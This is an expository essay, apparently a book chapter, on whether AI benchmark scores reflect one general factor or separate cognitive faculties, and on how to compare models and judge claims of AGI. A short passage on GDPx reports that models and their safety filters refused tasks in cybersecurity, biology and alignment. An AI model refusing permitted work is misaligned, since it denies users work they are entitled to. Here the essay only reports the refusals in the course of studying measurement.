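If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.73) / 10, or 76%, of the variance. A large first component therefore means that the average correlation is high. The figure of 0.73 is realistic because it is the median rank correlation that Epoch AI reports between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories, so the category makes only a small difference.

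Factor analysis splits each test score into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, which includes random error. It models only the shared part. When there is just one factor, its loading on a test is its correlation with that test. If the factor has loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on two tests, the tests should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If two tests in a large set correlate much more strongly than their loadings predict, they must have something else in common, and the researcher may need another factor.

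Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors or components to keep. They generate random data with the same number of models and tests, and keep only those that are larger than chance would produce.

### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's 1904 work that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI models show the same pattern more strongly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

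Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed scores on 12 benchmarks from 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, or 9.53 units out of 12 when each benchmark contributes one unit. This is far above the 1.79 units expected from random data. The second component explained 0.91 units, below the 1.57 expected from random data.

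The highest figure comes from Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, who found a first component with 90% of the variance in 19 models and five benchmarks. (G is the general factor, after the g that psychologists use for people.)

These results are not fully independent, because Zhu and Haznitrama and colleagues both took their scores from Artificial Analysis. The earlier studies that Zhu reviews also found different numbers of factors. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in 591 models. Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of the DeepMind framework, found three factors in 29 models in a 2023 study with three co-authors. Another team found eight in 60 models, using a more permissive rule for keeping factors.

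Part of the general factor is progress over time. A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will show high correlations between almost any two tests, because the new models are better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share of the common variance (the part that factor analysis tries to explain) from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Krakauer made a similar adjustment, the first component's share of the total variance fell from 90% to 77%.

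A large shared dimension remains after both adjustments. The adjustments also remove real improvement, since newer models have better data and training methods. But the adjusted figures are the relevant ones for a buyer comparing two models from the same month, because the part of the general factor that separates 2023 models from 2025 models doesn't help with that choice.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 groups of reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and partly tracked the number of parameters. When Kearns built a model that included size and stretched the differences between scores near 0% or 100%, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same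 split, so including size does not explain it. But when Zhu stretched scores in a similar way, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%. The strength of the general factor depends partly on how the scores are analysed.

### What the fall of the general factor means

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the share of variance that models have in common. On the five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups.

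Krakauer's explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training larger networks on more data, and then began to specialise, for example in code or long chains of reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% among models from September 2024 onward, but there were only four such models, too few for parallel analysis. In the larger samples, no second component passed the test.

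Seven models per period is also a small sample, and benchmark saturation, as well as specialisation, could have lowered the correlations. As scores approach 100%, differences in ability have less room to show, so random error makes up more of the remaining variance and correlations fall. Krakauer notes that saturated benchmarks no longer distinguish models well but does not rule out saturation as a cause of the decline.

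Krakauer also argues that models trade one ability off against another after the general factor is removed. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, and the average correlation was −0.24. Most of this results from the arithmetic of removing the factor. In the five-model example, subtracting the sum leaves only the difference between the tests, so a model with a higher remainder in mathematics must have an equally lower one in coding, and the correlation is exactly −1. With five tests that contribute equally to the general factor, each model's remainders must add up to zero. If the remainders also vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, almost exactly Krakauer's figure.

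The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. These pairs suggest narrower abilities beneath the general one, but neither matches a DeepMind faculty, because all four subjects would mostly count as reasoning or problem solving.

### What more dimensions add

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in a broader set of benchmarks. The first component accounts for only about half of the variance. The second contrasts agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, with vision and advanced mathematics. Its largest positive weights are on tests of office work, computer use and factory building in a video game, and its largest negative weights are on two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath.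 SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, is not among the heavily weighted benchmarks.

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, which explains the nickname, and GPT-5 scored lowest. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models, which may have affected the result. The pattern fits the view that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding. It also agrees with the weak evidence of specialisation that Ho and colleagues found in the scores that their single scale failed to predict.

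This difference does not match the divisions in the DeepMind taxonomy either. Operating a computer requires perceiving, planning and generating actions, which belong to three different faculties. Vision and mathematics also belong to different faculties, but they fall on the same side of the component.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want all of them. A single score would be reliable in the deep world but could mislead in the contingent one once a developer neglected an ability. Epoch AI sees the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

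Zhu tested directly whether several dimensions are more useful than one by hiding the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicting them from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the average accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors for 80.8%. This improvement was statistically reliable with the linear methods that fitted best, but the average predicted better with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also did better on average across the eight other benchmarks.

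So one number accounted for most of the predictive accuracy, and the extra dimensions accounted for about a sixth of the rest. Parallel analysis had supported only one factor in the same data. A dimension can therefore be too weak to pass that test and still improve predictions slightly.

In a larger study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They chose one with a general factor and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. On held-out data, this structure distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than the general factor alone (AUROC 0.95 versus 0.90). But a factor tied to one benchmark may reflect that benchmark's format or subject matter as much as any ability, and the result would hold even if none of the benchmarks measured what its name suggests.

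### A direct test of cognitive groups

None of these studies both sorted tests by cognitive faculty and checked whether the sorting helped. Hou and colleagues came closest with CogBattery. They sorted its 13 tasks by origin into five groups, such as cognitive control and metacognition.

If cognitive control is a real ability in models, a model that does unusually well on two control tasks should do unusually well on a third. Control tasks include the Stroop task, which requires naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, and the flanker task, which requires identifying a central symbol while ignoring its neighbours. Hou and colleagues left out one of the 23 model families at a time, fitted their method to the others, and predicted the missing family's score on each task in two ways. One prediction used the first principal component of the other 12 tasks. The other also used the average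 score on the other tasks in the same group, after removing what the first component already explained.

Using the tasks' cognitive groups reduced the prediction error by 3.02%, with a 95% interval from −5.85% to 6.01%. Hou and colleagues then tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, and 14.62% of these groupings did at least as well as the cognitive grouping. Grouping by response format, such as recalling a sequence or choosing a label, reduced the error by 4.63%, but its 95% interval also included zero.

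To check whether the null result could simply reflect weak tests, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which the groups were about as distinct as those they had found in people. The correct grouping ranked among the best 5% in 97 of the 100 simulations, so the comparison with random groupings would probably have detected groups that distinct. The interval around the improvement is a much weaker test, because it excluded zero in only 26 of the simulations.

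The human benchmark for that simulation came from 345 people who had done five of the tasks. Correlations between tasks in the same group were, on average, 0.158 higher than correlations between tasks in different groups for people, and 0.022 lower for models. But the interval for the difference between people and models included zero, so the comparison does not establish that task performance groups less neatly in models than in people.

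Tests grouped under one ability in people do not always belong together for AI models. Digit span and n-back, in which a test-taker judges whether each letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier, are both standard tests of working memory. Their scores correlated at 0.317 in people but only 0.076 in models. The models' scores were highly reliable, so noise does not explain the difference. For models, a single working-memory score based on these two tasks would combine largely unrelated results.

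The test has limits as a verdict on the DeepMind taxonomy:

- It covers five groups, not ten faculties, with only two or three tasks in each. Perception and generation have no group of their own.
- All 54 models are open-weight, and most are small.
- The memory tasks may not have tested memory at all, because the lists stayed visible to the models.
- The small improvement depended on the two metacognition tasks and one model family.

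Hou and colleagues conclude that the labels describe where the tasks came from, not established abilities of the models. They also caution that the cognitive groups' failure to beat random groupings does not prove that they are no better. DeepMind's ten faculties could still predict scores well with purpose-built tests, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Abilities that the benchmarks leave out

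A factor analysis can find only the dimensions that its tests measure. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, retrieval from long texts, instruction following and professional tasks. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it, so the resulting general factor does not cover visual perception. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting factor counts in earlier studies partly to a lack of diversity in their tests.

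The first dimension does tend to be smaller in sets of tests that reach beyond the usual benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% |
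| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | 39% |

The samples and methods differ too much to attribute the whole decline to the variety of the tests. CogBattery's tasks may also correlate less strongly because models respond oddly to some of them, such as by always making the same wager.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a classic test of abstract reasoning, picture puzzles in which the solver has to complete a pattern. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with each model's average on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is a hint at most. When the researchers combined the puzzles with their tests of working memory and flexibility, the correlation with the benchmarks was 0.86.

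This reply to the objection is therefore plausible but incomplete. New tests of attention, learning or social cognition may reveal separate dimensions, or their scores may correlate with the general factor, as scores on most earlier tests do.

### Weaknesses that all models share

A more serious problem for the objection is that correlations don't measure how well models do compared with people. In the five-model example, if the median adult scores 55 on the coding test, four of the models score higher. If every model's coding score were 40 points lower, the scores would be 20, 10, 30, 50 and 40, all below the median adult's. The correlation between the tests would still be 0.8, and the first component would still account for 90% of the variance.

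The same could happen with a real faculty. If all current models were poor at noticing their own errors, but those better at mathematics were slightly better at it, metacognition would fit the general factor well. A factor analysis would not reveal the shared weakness, whereas a cognitive profile would show a low score for every model. If every model scored zero on a test, the test would have no variance and the factor analysis could not include it.

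Defenders of single scores can reasonably reply that one capability number, on a fitted scale, can predict a high score on an easy test and a low score on a hard one. With human results for every test, researchers could turn that number into a predicted profile. But they would first have to build the tests for all ten faculties and collect the human baselines, which is most of the work a profile requires. The prediction would also be wrong for systems with unusual patterns of strengths, where a profile is most useful.

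### The general factor in people

People's test scores also share a general factor. According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. Psychologists still distinguish broader and narrower abilities beneath the general factor, so profiles can be useful even when one exists. But the general factor also predicts people's job performance and education well, so the human case does not show that profiles matter more than a single score.

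Because the models' scores are more highly correlated, the scores within a model's profile differ less from one another. If the first component of ten tests accounts for half of the variance, their average correlation is about 0.44. The difference between a person's scores on two of them then has a standard deviation about 1.05 times that of a single test. Zhu's benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, so the figure for models is about 0.65.

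That is still a sizeable gap, and it may be larger when measured against the variation among people. The 0.65 is in units based on how much models vary. If one such unit equaled two standard deviations among people, the gap would be 1.3 human standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 90th.

A general factor also does not have to come from a single general ability. Suppose there are five unrelated abilities and five tests, each drawing equally on four of the abilities and leaving out a different one. Any two tests share three abilities, so they correlate at 0.75, and the first component holds 80% of the variance. This is close to Zhu's figure, even though no ability contributes to all five tests. Several theories of human intelligence explain the general factor this way, including one by Kovacs and Conway that Burnell and colleagues cite when they describe how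 the faculties work together.

In that example, ten more tests of the same kind would add little to one score, while five tests that each isolated one ability would produce five unrelated scores. Burnell and colleagues' requirement that tasks target a specific ability is therefore very important here, but it is hard to meet when the faculties overlap.

### Overlaps within the taxonomy

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their faculties "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another". They wanted a practical framework for evaluation rather than a definitive account of cognition.

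How much the overlaps matter depends on what the ten scores are for. If they only report performance on ten kinds of task, they need not be independent, just as a school report can list physics and mathematics separately even though the same pupils tend to do well in both. But Burnell and colleagues want to use the tests to diagnose weaknesses, which requires stronger evidence. They would need to show, for example, that a low attention score predicts trouble on other tasks that require attention, including ones they never tested.

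Working memory is a difficult case because the taxonomy puts it under executive functions. A system that lost track of information while rotating a shape would score lower on executive functions but not on memory. Haznitrama and colleagues' results give some support for keeping these two faculties separate. In their test of spatial working memory, a player searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones. People did nearly perfectly when they could see their past moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. Several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version even with every past move in view, so their problem was using the information rather than remembering it.

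But the same test shows that a score can reflect the wrong faculty. When the researchers added a text description to the picture, GPT-5's score in one condition rose from 0.631 to 0.989, even though the text contained no new information about the state of the game. The low score on pictures alone therefore came largely from poor perception, but it would have counted as a weakness in executive functions.

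The boundary between attention and executive functions is unclear. Burnell and colleagues place the ability to focus on relevant information under attention, but note that psychologists often consider it an executive function. Ignoring distracting sights belongs to attention and suppressing a habitual response belongs to executive functions, but the Stroop task requires both. If researchers used it to measure both faculties, the two scores would correlate because they came from the same test, and a single failure would look like two weaknesses.

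Metacognitive control has a similar overlap with executive functions. The Turn Bench farm game, for example, was entered in the executive functions track, but carrying on after noticing a mistake is equally a failure of metacognitive control. The profile's shape would therefore depend partly on which faculty researchers assign such abilities to. They could reduce this problem by publishing scores for the narrower abilities and checking whether a conclusion still holds when they move the disputed ones to another faculty.

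Problem solving includes reasoning by design, along with planning, memory and other faculties. A weakness in reasoning should therefore lower both the reasoning and problem-solving scores, so the two are not independent evidence. The problem-solving score is still useful if it shows something the basic faculty scores do not. For example, if two systems have the same scores on all eight basic faculties but one solves far fewer problems, that system may be poor at combining its abilities.

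Researchers could check for this with a version of Zhu's method. They would fit a model that predicts problem-solving scores from scores on the eight basic faculties, then measure how much variation it leaves unexplained in systems not used for the fitting. If the predictions were nearly perfect, the profile wouldn't need a separate problem-solving score. The same check would work for social cognition.

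## How to compare two systems by their profiles

Unlike a ranking, a comparison of profiles does not always put two systems in order. One system is plainly better than another only if it scores at least as high on every faculty and higher on at least one. It then dominates the other system, and its weighted average can never be lower, however a buyer weights the faculties. If each system leads on some faculty, which one is better depends on the weights. For example, a buyer who cares only about memory might choose a different system than a buyer who cares only about attention.

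### How often one system dominates another

If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, two randomly chosen systems would each have an even chance of leading on any given faculty. One system would lead on all ten in only about one of every 500 comparisons (2 × 0.5¹⁰).

But AI abilities are correlated. The benchmarks in Zhu's study had an average correlation of 0.79. If the faculties correlated that strongly and scores followed bell curves, one system would dominate the other in about 45% of random pairs.

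Buyers usually compare leading systems with similar totals rather than random pairs, and dominance is least likely between such systems. If two systems have the same unweighted average, neither can dominate the other, because a lead on one faculty has to come with a deficit on another.

### How the weights decide

In the earlier example, system A scored 70 on every faculty, and system B scored 85 on eight of them and 10 on metacognition and social cognition. Let w be the combined weight of metacognition and social cognition, so that the other eight faculties share the remaining 1 − w. A's weighted average is always 70. B's is

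85 × (1 − w) + 10 × w = 85 − 75w

B leads when 85 − 75w is greater than 70, that is, when w is below 0.2. With equal weights, two of the ten faculties have a combined weight of exactly 0.2, so the plain averages tie.

| Use | Weight on metacognition and social cognition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 0.05 | 70 | 81.25 |
| Equal weights | 0.2 | 70 | 70 |
| Counselling | 0.5 | 70 | 47.5 |

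The weights for theorem proving and counselling are guesses. A theorem prover can use a program to check each step, so it depends less on noticing its own errors, and it rarely has to work out how anyone feels. A counsellor has to understand the client and recognise when that understanding is wrong.

Nobody can yet look up the right weights. With profiles of enough systems, researchers could estimate the weights by comparing faculty scores with job performance. Until then, a rough guess may be enough. For example, a clinic would choose A for any w between 0.3 and 0.7.

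The break-even weight depends on the size of each system's lead. B is 15 points ahead on one group of faculties and 60 behind on the other, so the two systems tie when the second group has a weight of 15 / (15 + 60), or 0.2. The same formula works for real benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had beaten its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two coding tests, by 56% to 37% and 62% to 54%, but lost on a third, DeepSWE, by 68% to 72%. Astra's average lead on the first two tests is 13.5 points and its deficit on DeepSWE is 4, so Sol comes out ahead only if DeepSWE has more than 77% of the weight. Few buyers would find the choice hard, even though Astra does not lead on every test.

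A weighted average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which may be wrong for some jobs. With w at 0.1, B beats A by 77.5 to 70, even if the job includes talking to distressed people. A buyer could avoid this by setting minimum scores before averaging. If the clinic required at least 50 on social cognition, B would fail whatever the weights.

The choice of scale can also change which system has the higher average. Suppose A is at the 70th percentile on every faculty, while B is at the 99th on eight and the 10th on the other two, which have a combined weight of w. Averaging percentiles puts B ahead when w is below 0.33. Averaging standard deviations from the human mean puts B ahead up to 0.50, because that scale gives more credit for reaching the 99th percentile. The choice of scale does not affect dominance, because the same system is higher on each faculty under either scale.

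### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, when Hong tested both on Epoch's own work. Their results differ more clearly on individual benchmarks. Most of the results in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The GDPx scores come from Kan and colleagues, and the last row uses the strict scoring rule of Humanity's First Exam.

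| Benchmark | What it tests | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics reasoning | Ahead | Behind |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | Factual knowledge | Ahead | Behind |
| HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge | Ahead | Behind |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | Behind | Ahead |
| AA-3D | Building interactive 3D scenes | 1,271 Elo | 1,318 Elo |
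| AA-Robotics | Understanding, planning and acting in the real world | 75 | 79 |
| GDPx | Tasks from eleven professional and research domains | 16.4% | 19.3% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Answering easy questions correctly every time | 73.7% | 92.4% |

Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra is better at everything. Someone who needs a physics problem solved has a reason to try Fable 5.2 first, and someone building 3D scenes has a reason to start with GPT-6.2 Astra. Their ranking also depends on which total score is used, since Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' overall index and GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx.

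These benchmark scores are not faculty scores. AA-Omniscience accuracy comes closest, but it covers only one part of memory. AA-Robotics mixes perception, planning and the generation of actions, so the four-point gap could come from any of them. None of the eight benchmarks isolates attention, learning or social cognition, so the table can't show which model is better at any of these. The scores also aren't percentiles of a representative human sample.

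### Testing a model or a whole system

A comparison also depends on what researchers include in each system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, with its instructions and built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their products work and the parts may be hard to separate. Results for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product's performance. They acknowledge one drawback of this approach, which is that the intelligence researchers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

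The harness can change a system's score greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

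| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between their scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Extra reasoning also appears more useful with the Standard harness, where going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points, than with the Provider Adapter, where it adds less than one.

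The better result also cost less. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the Standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098.

If researchers used these games to score learning, a Standard result could make GPT-6 Astra look like a mediocre learner, partly because the model had to write down any information it would need later. A Provider Adapter result could put the same model near the top of the scale.

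A harness can also remove the difference between two models. Claude Opus 5 had a listed score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% with Opus 5, and NVIDIA reported 100% with the same model in its own agent system. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when enabling retained reasoning and condensed conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

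ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Provider Adapter results are more useful to a company that will use those features, while Standard results are more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model itself contributes, although a shared harness can still favour models that write good notes.

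ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it run code. The model wrote its own planners, search programs and small software libraries for the games. Because the human testers had no such tools, ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Web search, an example from Burnell and colleagues, can make a comparison between two AI systems uneven. If only one system can search during a test of historical knowledge, the test compares that system's searching with the other's memory. Blocking search for both would compare their memories, and allowing it for both would compare their ability to find information. A buyer may well want the second comparison, but its results should not be listed under "memory".

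A system also includes its safety filters, which sometimes block a model from attempting tasks in GDPx's cybersecurity, biology and alignment domains. Kan and colleagues therefore published another leaderboard that leaves those domains out and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI leads both leaderboards, and Kan and colleagues think either could be called the correct one, because a blocked model is less useful but not necessarily less intelligent.

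It can be hard to tell which part of a system caused a refusal. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra's filters were weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, but that the new model itself refused some tasks the old filters would have blocked. Testing the models without filters could make GPT-6.2 Astra look less capable on those tasks, even though either system would refuse a user's request.

### How large a difference has to be

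Small differences between profiles may be due to chance. Suppose two systems' scores on a faculty each have a standard error of three points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. A gap then has to be larger than about eight points to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

Comparing two systems on ten faculties requires a stricter standard than comparing them on one. With ten independent tests at 95% confidence, two identical systems would appear to differ on at least one faculty about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring a gap of about 12 points instead of 8 would reduce that rate to about 5%.

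GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 47 Elo points over Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-3D is probably real. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Astra's work in about 57% of direct comparisons. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a 95% confidence interval of 1,246 to 1,297. If Astra's interval is equally wide, each score has a standard error of about 13 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 18. The lead is more than two and a half times that, even though the two intervals overlap slightly.

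The 2.9-point lead on GDPx is harder to judge. If all 206 tasks counted equally and each was pass or fail, the lead would amount to about six tasks. If the models differed on only six tasks and Astra passed all of them, chance would produce a result that one-sided about 3% of the time. But if they differed on 30 tasks, with Astra passing 18 and Fable the other 12, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. Readers need the results for each task to tell which case is closer to the truth.

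Comparing both systems with the same human sample reduces the uncertainty in the gap between them. The sample cannot change which system scored higher, only how many people score between them. If the systems are truly at the 50th and 60th percentiles, a sample of 100 will include an average of ten people between them, with a standard error of three. Treating the percentiles as independent estimates would give a standard error of seven. Researchers could check whether one system dominates the other without a human baseline, but they would not know whether the gaps were large by human standards.

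Repeating the tests may not correct flaws in their design. If every attention task used pictures, a system with poor vision would seem less attentive than its rival, and more runs would only give a more precise estimate of that misleading gap.

### Why a buyer needs to test the actual task

Burnell and colleagues see cognitive tests as a complement to trying a system on the work it will do, not a substitute for it. Cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails, and tests of real workflows can help people decide whether to deploy it.

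Epoch's trials on its own work support this advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch also learned from the tests that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so the team removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. The team could not have inferred from a high score for planning or visual perception that the charts were good enough to publish.

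Time and cost can rule out a system with an excellent profile. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, and needed more than four minutes to begin answering. Such a delay may be fine for an overnight proof search, but it would make the model useless for live counselling, even if it had perfect social cognition. A faster setting might solve the problem, but it could also lower the faculty scores, so the buyer would need results for that setting.

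Token prices don't help much in estimating the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). The two scores cover different sets of tasks, because Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model took over.

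The best choice can also be a model with a lower total score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, prefers the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for editing and keeps Fable 5.2 for harder jobs. Opus 5.5 also scores higher than Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests in which a judge evaluates finished work. One writer's preference is weak evidence about editing in general, but buyers can try both models on a few of their own documents.

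### The case for keeping a total

Researchers can report both a profile and a total score, as *A Definition of AGI* does. Readers can then use the profile, which cannot be recovered from the total, to recalculate the total with different weights.

A total can also reveal a difference that the separate scores miss. Suppose one system is better than another on all ten faculties, but each true lead is only as large as the standard error of the difference. If the errors are independent, the better system would score higher on all ten in only about 18% of evaluations, and most of its individual leads would be too small to distinguish from random error. Averaging the scores partly cancels the errors, so the average lead is √10, or about 3.2, times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the system is better overall.

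People would still rank systems if the total were left out. Readers would probably calculate their own averages, and companies could choose weights that favoured their products. An official total with published weights would at least let others see how much each faculty counted.

The main risk is that people will read the overall score and ignore the profile. Publishing the lowest faculty score beside the overall score would help. Systems A and B would both have an overall score of 70, but A's lowest faculty score would be 70 and B's would be 10.

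## What a profile can show about claims of AGI

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already made a slightly weaker claim, quoted by AGI Society: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nobody had a cognitive profile of GPT-6 Astra to compare with these statements. A profile could have provided strong evidence against them, but only weak evidence for them.

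### The claims and the replies

NVIDIA had a stake in the matter. It made the chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, covered an earlier declaration of AGI by Huang on 30 March, less than two weeks after Google announced the DeepMind framework and five months before GPT-6 Astra came out.

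Brockman was more guarded. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" because people define it differently, and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's definition, systems generally smarter than humans, but AGI Society found no particular definition in either executive's statement. Even OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which abilities count or which humans a system has to outdo.

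Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Marcus also objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", in a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed instead to a test of ten very different tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They regard success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

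Forrester, a research and consulting firm, thinks Huang's statement sounded more like marketing than measurement but agrees with its conclusion. Its analysts complain that critics keep moving the definition of AGI toward superintelligence, and they think several of Marcus's ten tasks already require superintelligence. Forrester published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025, which call for software that learns new skills, collaborates, and builds its own tools. Publishing criteria a year early guards against choosing a definition to fit the result. Forrester then declared that a system had reached AGI, though it judged the system just barely over the threshold on two of the three criteria.

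Google DeepMind holds that AGI is close but not here yet. On 16 September it launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the launch essay's definition requires an AGI to have every cognitive ability that the human brain has. According to the essay, today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but "we expect those gaps to ...". Shane Legg, who co-wrote the March framework and is one of the institute's directors, told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI.

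There is no generally accepted test of AGI, so AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's published results with the many tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's Imitation Game. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Without a distribution of human scores, readers cannot tell from either percentage whether the model is above or below most people.

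AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The work is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but even a correct proof would not raise the problem-solving score in Astra's profile, because another model produced it.

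### The argument from one weak faculty

With a complete profile, a sceptic could argue against a claim of AGI as follows:

1. An AGI must match the breadth of human cognition.
2. The ten faculties make up that breadth.
3. The tests measure the faculties.
4. The system scores below the human level on at least one faculty.
5. The system is therefore not an AGI.

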